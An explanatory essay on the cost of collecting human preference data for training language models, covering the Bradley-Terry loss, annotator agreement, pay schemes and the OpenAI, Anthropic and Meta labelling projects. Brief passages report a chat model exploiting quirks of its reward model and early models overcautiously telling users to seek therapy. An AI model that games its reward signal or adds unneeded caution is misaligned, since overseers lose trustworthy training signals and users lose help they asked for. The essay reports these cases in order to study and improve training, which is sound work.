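# Human preference data for language models: what it costs and how the cost can be cut

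## What preference data is and why collecting it takes sustained work

After the first and longest phase of training, a large language model can continue text fluently, but it may respond to a plain question with rambling or scraps of web pages. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes post-training as a mix of three methods: imitating good example answers, learning from human preferences, and training on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

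Preference data are used to teach language models what people prefer. Each record states which of two answers to the same request a person preferred. Developers rely on these comparisons because nobody has managed to write a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful reply, but most people can say which of two attempts is clearer or more tactful. Collecting the data takes sustained work because people have to read the answers before judging them, they often disagree, and developers will soon change the model that produced the answers.

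### One pair, followed into training

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man is going on his first date, a cycle ride to the beach, and asks for advice on what to bring and do. One model's summary opens "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago" and asks what to bring. Another model's opens "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", asks for tips and mentions his nerves. A person called an annotator reads the post and both summaries and marks the one that would better serve someone who cannot see the post. If she marks the second, the post, the second summary (chosen) and the first (rejected) form one preference pair. A preference dataset is a collection of such pairs, and Stiennon and colleagues released one with 64,832.

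A preference label rates an answer only relative to another answer. Lambert points out that an annotator may see two wrong answers and mark the less wrong one, and that a model can still learn from that choice.

To turn many choices into a training signal, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that converts pairwise comparisons into scores. It gives every answer a hidden score r and sets the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

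P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction.

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to output one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. The loss would be 0.31 if the reward model scored the cycling summary one point above its rival, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. In the second case, training would push the two scores towards the annotator's order. After enough pairs, the reward model can score summaries that nobody has read.

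In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its starting version, partly to keep its summaries close to the kind that the reward model had seen. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, write out its loss. The sigmoid stays, but the score r gives way to

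β × log(probability of the answer under the model in training / its probability under a frozen starting copy),

where the constant β controls how far the model may stray from that copy. Training therefore raises the chosen answer directly, relative to the rejected one. RLHF and DPO consume the same records, so the choice between them does little to the labelling bill.

### Choosing, rating and writing

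The annotator could have written the ideal summary herself, and developers do buy such demonstrations. But telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, and Lambert treats this as a core intuition behind preference data. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different commercial model. Most readers could pick a favourite within a minute or so, but few could write either poem in that time.

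She could also have given each summary its own rating from 1 to 5, but one person's 4 may be another's 3. In a comparison, the annotator only has to put two answers in order, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses only that order. Annotators often also mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale that may or may not allow ties, and developers then usually reduce the mark to chosen and rejected. A developer can also collect ratings and pair a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one to form a comparison.

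Whether comparing is also faster than rating depends on how much there is to read. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds per item to compare paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate them. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports no significant time advantage in a test with only eight participants, since a comparison roughly doubles the captions to read. Language model answers also have to be read and are usually far longer than captions, so the reason to compare them is almost entirely consistency rather than speed.

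### Why the work goes on

Annotators spend much of their time reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. Marking the passages they liked and disliked added only 36 seconds, probably because the choice already required careful reading. *PlaylistEval* (2026) reports median times of 7 to 11 minutes across workers for comparing a pair of answers to a question about video, and these workers also had to write at least 20 words to explain each choice. An annotator who hurries can save most of those minutes but loses accuracy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferring a fluent wrong answer because it sounds right as a common error in preference data. It suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies, which take more time and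 require higher wages.

The labels are also noisy, so someone has to supervise the labelling. The standard measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer. Random guessing would produce 50%. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed on 72% of the training comparisons, even though the researchers had paid to train them and kept giving them feedback. To measure agreement, the researchers drew between 10 and 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. They also checked for drift, a slow change in the criteria that people apply, by inserting one standard type of comparison into new batches and tracking the preference rate. The rate stayed roughly constant, but checking it meant paying for extra comparisons.

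The third source of continuing work is the model itself, which changes during training. On-policy data are preference pairs whose answers come from the model in training or a recent version of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that they matter for DPO because the model's text grows less like the text in the old pairs as training proceeds, so the loss ends up correcting answers the model would no longer give. A reward model has a similar problem. It learned to distinguish between answers from an earlier model, and the current model's answers may differ in ways that no annotator has judged.

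*CroCo* (2026) offers a fairly clean test of how much staleness hurts. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs of its own answers. When the pairs came from another model and everything else stayed the same, its scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. But *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reports that a small model, Phi-2, got worse when it trained on its own answers, perhaps because they were too poor or too alike to teach it much. On-policy data therefore seem a sensible default, with exceptions, but they are expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that methods which consult a judge throughout training can raise annotation costs considerably. It describes a compromise in which one batch of fresh answers is generated before training starts or resumes and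 mixed with older pairs. For Llama 2, Meta collected preference data repeatedly, as a later section describes.

Fresh pairs, which come from the current model, are also harder to label because two answers from one model tend to resemble each other. When Stiennon and colleagues compared two random samples from a single trained model, they agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. They agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human-written one.

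### The bill

The labour cost is a product, with some awkward additions:

cost = pairs × votes per pair × time per vote × hourly wage + recruitment + training + checking + discarded work.

As an illustration, collecting three votes on each of 10,000 pairs of responses, at four minutes per vote, would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. At $20 an hour, the 30,000 votes would cost $40,000 before overheads, which is $4 per pair or $1.33 per vote.

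The last figure roughly matches that of Banerjee and colleagues, who put the labour cost of a human preference sample at $1.30 by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill by the number of samples it produced. The match doesn't count for much, because the result changes in direct proportion to every factor. At 419 seconds per vote, the same 10,000 pairs would cost about $70,000. At $8.23 an hour, the average pay in *PlaylistEval*, they would cost about $16,500. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which needed people with legal training, gives typical rates of $100 to $150 an hour for those it recruited through Snorkel AI, and at those rates the pairs would cost between $200,000 and $300,000. The wage varies more than any other factor in the formula, and it depends mostly on who is able to judge the answers.

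If a fifth of the pairs are unusable, the developer has to buy 12,500 to keep 10,000, which raises the cost from $40,000 to $50,000. Lambert expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches, while both sides are still working out what they want. He also warns that data that do not fit an existing training pipeline often become outdated before anyone uses them. A data vendor, which recruits annotators and sells their work, will do much of the organising, but even a small contract costs roughly half a million dollars.

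### What disagreement costs

Noise enters the bill through the number of votes, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that annotators judge independently, and that each is right with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)² = 2p² − 2p + 1.

Double this and subtract one, and the result is 4p² − 4p + 1, which is (2p − 1)². Therefore

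(2p − 1)² = 2a − 1.

This is handy because nobody can observe p without an answer key, whereas measuring a only takes two people who label the same pairs.

Now count a right vote as +1 and a wrong vote as −1. The sum of n votes is n(2p − 1) on average, while random swings grow only with the square root of n. The majority errs when the swings wipe out the lead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound in probability theory, caps the chance of that at e^(−n(2p − 1)²/2). To push the error below some level ε it is therefore enough to buy

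n = 2 log(1/ε) / (2a − 1)

votes per pair. For a given level of confidence, the votes grow roughly as 1/(2a − 1).

Two published agreement rates show the effect. In their main evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% for the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues published in 2022. Ten points may not sound like much, but 2a − 1 falls from 0.46 to 0.26, and the rule asks for 1.8 times as many votes. For small numbers of votes the rule is too kind, since it ignores that the votes of better annotators also scatter less. The exact probabilities are harsher:

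| | a = 0.73 | a = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one annotator is right (p) | 84% | 75% |
| Chance that a majority of three is right | 93% | 85% |
| Votes needed for a majority that is right 93% of the time | 3 | 7 |
| Labour for 10,000 pairs, at 4 minutes and $20 an hour | $40,000 | about $93,000 |

We can check the model against one real result. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on pairs with enough shared labels, replacing a single label with the most common of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If we start from 72% and assume the researchers are as fallible as the labellers, the model predicts a rise to 78%, which is a good fit for such a crude model.

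Even so, they usually bought one label per comparison and spent the money on more comparisons. A reward model averages over many pairs, so it can tolerate some wrong labels, and they found that keeping even low-confidence labels worked better than dropping them. Noise still costs money, because the developer has to buy extra pairs instead of extra votes on each pair. Repeated labels matter most where each label has to be reliable, as in a test set.

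Annotators also differ in skill. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, let p vary from worker to worker and measure the quality of a crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)². They prove that the votes needed per task grow as (1/q) log(1/ε) in the worst case. Their method infers each worker's reliability from how well her answers fit those of others, weights her votes accordingly, and comes within a constant factor of that limit. Plain majority voting can need votes in proportion to 1/q². If half the annotators in a crowd are always right and half guess, two picked at random agree 62.5% of the time, close to the 63% above, and q is 0.5. Constants aside, majority voting then needs twice as many votes as the weighted method, because 1/q² is 4 and 1/q is 2. Finding out who is guessing could therefore save about half the votes, which is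 a decent argument for paying supervisors.

### Where more votes do not help

All of this assumes that each pair has a right answer, which is not always true. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two preference datasets and found that annotators had clearly preferred different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. One of the prompts is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer goes through the considerations in 356 words and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the person, so annotators can disagree without either being mistaken.

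The authors attributed more than 75% of the disagreements at least partly to length, technical depth or a prompt that allowed several readings. Outright errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the sampled cases from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. These percentages are approximate, because the authors judged the samples themselves and agreed only moderately about the causes. Even so, more votes won't remove disagreements that come from differences in taste or interpretation. If 55 people in 100 prefer the short answer about necklaces, a thousand votes will give a precise estimate of that share, but it will stay near 55%.

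A majority label hides how many annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score pairs of answers that divide annotators about as decisively as pairs on which everyone agrees, even when the models train on every individual vote. Training a language model on those scores pushes it firmly towards one side of a question of taste. Their alternative predicts a spread of rewards for each answer instead of a single number, and it was noticeably better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random variation, which averaging removes, from systematic variation, which a model could learn. Developers can preserve the systematic variation or average it away. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sets this out as one of their design choices, and existing projects handle it very differently.

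An agreement rate of 63% could come from careless readers with identical tastes or from careful readers with different ones, and a majority vote is worth taking only in the first case. Discussion can help distinguish the two. When the OpenAI researchers talked over their summary comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that much of their disagreement had come from oversight or different readings of the criteria (though people in a discussion also give way to each other). Discussion seems unlikely to have the same effect in the necklace example.

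## OpenAI's hired labellers: paying for careful judgement

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI ran three projects that trained language models on the judgements of people it paid. The 2020 project produced the summary comparisons described above. The project before it had gone wrong, and OpenAI changed much of how it managed its labellers in response.

### Fast labels and copied sentences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage of fiction in a given style, either cheerful or vividly descriptive, and two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Workers from Scale AI, a data vendor, supplied the labels. They read each text and picked the best of four possible outputs, which spread the time spent reading the text over more outputs.

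Style was easy to train. After the model was trained on 5,000 labels, people preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 labels did hardly any better.

For summaries, the researchers bought up to 60,000 labels, but the trained model mostly copied. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They slightly preferred the output of a trivial rule, which returns the first three sentences of the text, to the model's summaries.

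The model may have copied because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying model's summaries were accurate in 26 of the Reddit cases and 29 of the news cases, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The researchers had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy and hadn't mentioned copying, so the model arguably did what the researchers asked.

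That doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labellers were saving time by mainly checking whether sentences appeared in the source, which is quick to do. The agreement rates gave them some reason to suspect this. When choosing one of four outputs, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a Scale labeller agreed only about 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

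Ziegler and colleagues also blamed the way they had collected the labels. In the main summarising runs, they collected labels while the model trained. The system sent the current model's summaries to Scale, kept at least 1,000 requests waiting, and retrained the reward model 19 times. Fresh data seemed to help, since people preferred the resulting model about 65% of the time to one trained only with labels on the original model's summaries. But Scale had to return labels so quickly that by the time it identified a poor worker, some of that worker's labels could already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers concluded that data quality had limited their results and that continuous collection had made it worse. They recommended collecting labels in batches, training on each batch before collecting labels on the new model's output.

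A bug showed how little contact the researchers had with their labellers. One night it reversed the sign of the reward, though the model still wrote fluently. Because the instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write only that, and the researchers didn't find out until they woke up. They later wished for something like the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory stop the production line.

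### Hourly pay and a chat room

Stiennon and colleagues kept the Reddit posts and the basic method but changed how they worked with labellers. They compared many summaries themselves, hired a few people to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. They recruited from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. New labellers received paid training, and after some comparisons they were immediately told which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers did not keep labellers who were too slow or disagreed with them too often.

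The work was also different. Before seeing the post, a labeller wrote down what she took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that she would have missed if she had already read the post. She then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident she was. She could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and sometimes a researcher went through disagreements with her on a video call. The researchers collected labels in large batches and fired the weakest performers.

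All this took "thousands of labeler hours" and a good deal of the researchers' own time. If thousands means somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 hours, the 64,832 comparisons took roughly two to nine minutes each. At an illustrative $15 an hour, they would have cost between $30,000 and $150,000. The researchers could not afford the obvious control experiment, which was to pay for the same number of hours of summary writing and train a model on the results. (Other researchers have since reused the comparisons, including in a test of what a fixed budget buys.)

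Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. We can't compare these figures directly with those from 2019, because guessing succeeds half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. A common correction asks how far agreement gets from chance towards perfection:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

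| Reddit summaries | Chance | Between researchers | Researcher and labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, four options | 25% | 61%, corrected 0.48 | 38% or 46% (the paper gives both), corrected 0.17 or 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, two options | 50% | 73%, corrected 0.46 | 77%, corrected 0.54 |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, so the improvement probably came from the labellers rather than from an easier task. The comparison is imperfect, because different models wrote the summaries and the correction doesn't make two-way and four-way choices perfectly comparable. The researchers had also selected and trained the labellers to agree with them, so the 77% partly measures how well the labellers had learned the researchers' taste.

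The models improved too. People preferred the summaries of a small model trained on these labels to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave the first three sentences of news articles an average of 6.2 out of 7 and the human-written summaries only 5.5. The same preference had looked suspicious in 2019. To understand it, the researchers examined 20 cases in which a labeller had preferred the opening sentences by at least three points. In 13, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because its author had assumed that readers knew the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The opening sentences' greater length also explained part of the preference. The labellers therefore had good reasons for their scores, and the 2019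 labellers may have been less careless about news articles than their employers thought.

Once the poor labellers had gone, leaving out the work of remaining labellers with lower agreement rates did not make the reward model more accurate. Doubling the amount of data raised its accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. Money therefore looks better spent on choosing and training labellers at the start than on filtering their labels afterwards.

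### A screening test for forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) moved from summaries to a wide range of requests and introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, with at most 200 from any one user. Labellers had to write the prompts for the first version themselves, because few customers were sending ordinary GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction.

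OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same prompt, and wrote their own answers to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, looking for roughly 75% agreement, and graded the written answers. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they knew well enough to recognise offensive content. OpenAI then onboarded the contractors, gave them detailed instructions for each task, and kept in close contact with them throughout the project. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical study of these systems, remarks that OpenAI's description of training its labellers could almost describe training the model.

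The labellers wrote example answers for some of the roughly 13,000 prompts in one dataset and ranked the model's outputs for the 33,000 prompts in another. A further 31,000 prompts needed no labels, because the reward model scored the answers to them. This data was enough to train a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT whose outputs labellers preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

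The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, much like the summary labellers, whereas researchers at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. It is unclear whether the screening test raised agreement. For evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and they agreed with one another about 77% of the time. The test may still have helped with sensitive content, which made up much of the test and which a general agreement rate does little to measure. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not with human values at large.

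### Many pairs from one reading

InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains a verdict on every possible pair of them, which makes

K(K − 1)/2

pairs: 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,000 prompts would therefore give somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers each labeller ranked.

The saving is in reading. Suppose that the prompt and each answer take a minute to read, and ignore the time needed to sort them, which in reality grows with K:

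| Answers ranked | Reading time | Pairs | Reading time per pair | Independent yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 minutes | 1 | 180 seconds | 1 |
| 4 | 5 minutes | 6 | 50 seconds | 4.6 |
| 9 | 10 minutes | 36 | 17 seconds | 18.5 |

The last column shows why pairs from one ranking carry less information than the same number of separate pairs. If a labeller puts A above B and B above C, A's win over C follows and adds no information. Nine answers can be ranked in 9! = 362,880 orders, and identifying one of them takes log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 yes/no questions. By that measure, ranking nine answers is about five and a half times as efficient as comparing two, while counting pairs suggests a factor of almost eleven.

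Ranking several answers together also lets one mistake affect several labels. If a labeller overlooks an invented fact and ranks the worst of nine answers first, 8 of the 36 pairs are wrong. With 36 separate comparisons, one lapse would usually spoil only one label.

Each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs, so when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model memorised particular answers and overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by treating all the pairs from one ranking as a single training example. This also saved computation, since the reward model then had to process each answer only once. Picking the best of four, as Ziegler's labellers did, gives less information than a full ranking because it doesn't show how the other three answers compare.

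### When the buyer cannot see effort

Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, so labellers gained nothing by rushing through comparisons, but they also gained nothing by concentrating more than they had to to keep their jobs. Economists call this problem moral hazard, where one side chooses how hard to work and the other pays without being able to see that choice. The problem is acute for preference labels because a careless label looks exactly like a careful one.

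A buyer can check some of the items and pay a bonus for each check that the labeller passes. Suppose she values her time at $15 an hour, so that an extra minute of care costs her $0.25. Care raises her chance of passing a check from 0.5 to 0.9, the buyer checks one item in ten, and she can't tell which. With a bonus of B dollars per passed check, the extra minute earns her on average

0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) × B = 0.04B.

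A labeller gains by taking care only if 0.04B is more than $0.25, so the bonus, B, has to exceed $6.25. In general, the bonus has to exceed the cost of care divided by the product of the share of items checked and the increase in the chance of passing.

The buyer can recover much of the bonus money by lowering basic pay. With a bonus of $6.25 per passed check, a careful labeller collects about $0.56 per item in bonuses and a careless one $0.31. If the buyer cuts the basic rate by $0.31 per item, the careful labeller is as well off as a careless one was before the scheme, and the buyer has paid only the extra $0.25 per item that compensates for the effort of being careful. The labeller does take on some risk, because a careful one passes nine checks out of ten on average over 100 items, but about one time in 14 bad luck will leave her with seven or fewer.

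The 0.9 probability that a careful labeller passes a check is the weak assumption. If a check compares her choice with an expert's, and careful people agree on only 73% of pairs, the bonus has to exceed $10.87. If they agree on 63%, it has to exceed $19.23.

Buyers can avoid this by using test items with known answers, often called golden questions. In 2019, Scale had a few trusted labellers work through a large pool of examples, kept those on which they agreed, and mixed them into the freelancers' real work. Scale removed anyone who did badly on them. However, the test items all came from the original model. As training changed the model's writing, the real items began to look different, and an observant freelancer could have learned to recognise the test items and be careful only on those. Items on which several people agree also tend to be easy, so passing them is weak evidence of care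 on close calls. Test answers also cost money without adding to the dataset. Ziegler and colleagues note that in a short project, finding good workers can easily take more labels than the training.

### Asking the same person twice

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a different check: showing an annotator some of her own items again to see whether she gives the same answer. In their model, she labels some of her items with care and tosses a coin for the rest, and the buyer wants to know the share η that she labels with care.

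Checking against an expert is a poor way to find out. Liu and colleagues calculated how many items a buyer would have to inspect per annotator on four real datasets, under the generous assumption that the buyer knows what share of people prefer each answer. The number was between 100 and 500 on three of the datasets, and far lower on the fourth because one answer was usually clearly better. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week, inspecting several hundred of them is hardly practical, and a buyer with enough experts to do it could have them label the data instead.

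Suppose that 70% of people prefer the same answer in each pair. A fully careful annotator then matches an equally careful expert with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, while an annotator who answers a fifth of her items at random matches the expert 56.4% of the time. A buyer who counts only matches needs about 10,000 checks to tell them apart with a 5% risk of error either way. Having each annotator judge her own items again removes the effect of differences in taste between people. If a careful person changes her mind 5% of the time, the careful annotator repeats her answer on 95% of the items and the partly random one on 86%, so about 110 repeats are enough.

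Liu and colleagues then compare two ways to base pay on such checks. The buyer can pay a single bonus for passing, say, 90 checks out of 100, or pay the same amount for every check passed, as in the $6.25 example. They measure how far each scheme falls short of the ideal case in which the buyer can see η directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the single bonus and 1/n for payment per check. They prove that no contract can achieve a faster rate than 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the single bonus's shortfall to about 44% of what it was, and the other scheme's to 25%.

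The reason is that a single bonus rewards extra care only near the threshold. An annotator well above or well below it gains little by reading more closely. To keep her careful, the buyer has to leave some risk that she will miss the bonus through bad luck, and people want to be paid for bearing risk. The result depends on annotators being able to vary their care continuously. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a single bonus does better when they can choose only between a few levels of effort.

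This work combines theory with existing datasets, and real annotators may not respond to pay so precisely. For one thing, they would need to know how much care improves their odds. Repeat items seem easier to justify than any exact payment formula, because they are cheap and need no experts.

### Workers who pass the task on

Golden questions and repeat items would not catch a labeller who hands the work to a language model, because a decent model gives the expected answer to an easy question and will usually give it again a week later. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, summarise research abstracts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and finished text that 33 to 46% of them had used a language model.

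The study was small and looked at writing, which people are especially tempted to hand over to a model, so its figure doesn't apply directly to comparisons. But AI use is also harder to detect in comparisons, because a click leaves no text to examine. The bonus can make the problem worse, since it goes to whoever passes the most checks, and that person may well be using a good model. The buyer then unknowingly pays human wages for AI labels. Written explanations, like the interpretations that Stiennon and colleagues asked for, leave some evidence, although a model can write those too.

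### People without a settled opinion

Repeat items work well only if careful people give stable answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that some people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that many others make up a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

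The evidence comes from two datasets of scores out of 100. People scored answers from language models in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of identical or very similar items scored by the same person, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found 136 such gaps among 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

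They examined 44 PRISM cases in which the repeated item was identical. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real opinion, mostly about trivial content like greetings, and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. In one of the 14, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 the other. The answer could look balanced on one day and evasive on another. The sample is small, though, and the categories depend on judgement.

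Carelessness would explain many of these cases just as well. A bored person might score "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with wording and type of content. This reasonably answers the claim that inattention explains everything, but attention also lapses more easily on some items than on others, so inattention could still explain some of the variation.

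Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues take these results to mean that inconsistency pushes verdicts towards leniency. But the scale itself could produce some of the correlation, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent and will also look strict. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

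Comparisons should be less affected than scores, since annotators only have to put the answers in order. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. But their argument weakens the case for repeat items when the answers are close in quality. If careful people change their minds on 20% of repeated pairs instead of 5%, the example above needs about 530 repeats instead of 110, and a buyer who doesn't know the true figure may fire honest people for being undecided. It would be safer to judge effort on repeated pairs with an obvious answer. If an annotator is consistent on those but not on the rest, a larger bonus is unlikely to help, because she is already being careful.

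## Llama 2: more than a million comparisons in weekly batches

As the first section explained, a reward model may misjudge answers unlike those it was trained on. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) argues that this risk lies in high-scoring answers. RLHF trains the language model to produce them, but the reward model's training data contains few, because the starting model's answers mostly scored low. To address the problem, Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 collected new comparisons from their annotators roughly every week, using answers from a newer model.

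### Twenty people and a chatbot

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had people chat with a 52-billion-parameter model and choose between two replies at every turn. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-only task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour from the model (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply.

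About 80% of the data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork. Upwork made it easy to pay by the hour, which encouraged better conversations, but the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster. On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic invited only US-based workers with the "master" qualification, because spot checks suggested that the wider pool did worse work. Roughly 20 of these workers accounted for about 80% of the data.

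The researchers vetted those 20 workers by reading their side of the conversations. They guessed that people who wrote well and asked interesting questions would also judge well, and writing is quicker to check than labels. They gave the workers hardly any definition of "helpful" and did not remove anyone for disagreeing with the researchers. OpenAI had done nearly the opposite, which probably explains some of the gap in agreement rates. Anthropic's 63% agreement rate comes from about 320 comparisons that its researchers later labelled themselves. The workers also often preferred replies that contained dead links, since nobody expected them to check facts.

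The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned only from the workers' choices. With 320 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the difference could easily be chance. If the difference is real, it may be because averaging over many comparisons cancels some of the noise in the workers' choices.

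Asking workers to pick the more harmful reply turned out to be a mistake, because the model learned what to avoid from data that contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. Some early versions of the model told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers pick the better reply instead.

### What the later rounds added

Anthropic collected the data in three stages. The first stage used the initial model and yielded 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones. The second used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several replies (usually 16 here) and a reward model selects the best. This stage added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 red-teaming ones. In the last stage, workers talked to RLHF-trained models for about five weeks and made another 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Roughly every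 week, the researchers trained new reward models on all the comparisons so far, used those to train new chat models, and gave the chat models to the workers.

One experiment shows why the researchers collected comparisons in weekly batches. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a chat model to score well on only the first. For about 150,000 training samples, the two reward models gave similar scores. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the chat model had begun to exploit quirks of the reward model it was training against. The test may understate the problem, because two reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

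The researchers also tested whether fresher comparisons help. They trained one chat model on the 44,000 early comparisons and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 from each stage. The settings were otherwise identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model, so the improvement can't be due to more data. Freshness may not fully explain it, because the later answers were also better and came from a wider range of models, and the researchers thought the workers comparing them had probably improved.

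Later comparisons were harder to learn from. The final reward model predicted the workers' choice 74% of the time on the first stage's test pairs, 70% on the second's and 67% on the third's. As a model improves, both of its replies are more often good, so the same payment buys a less decisive label.

### How Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons

Meta ran a similar cycle on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, the assistant version of its openly released Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company first bought example answers. Meta stopped at 27,540, partly because a check of 180 examples showed that the model's answers were often as good as those written by people. It then put more of the annotation effort into comparisons.

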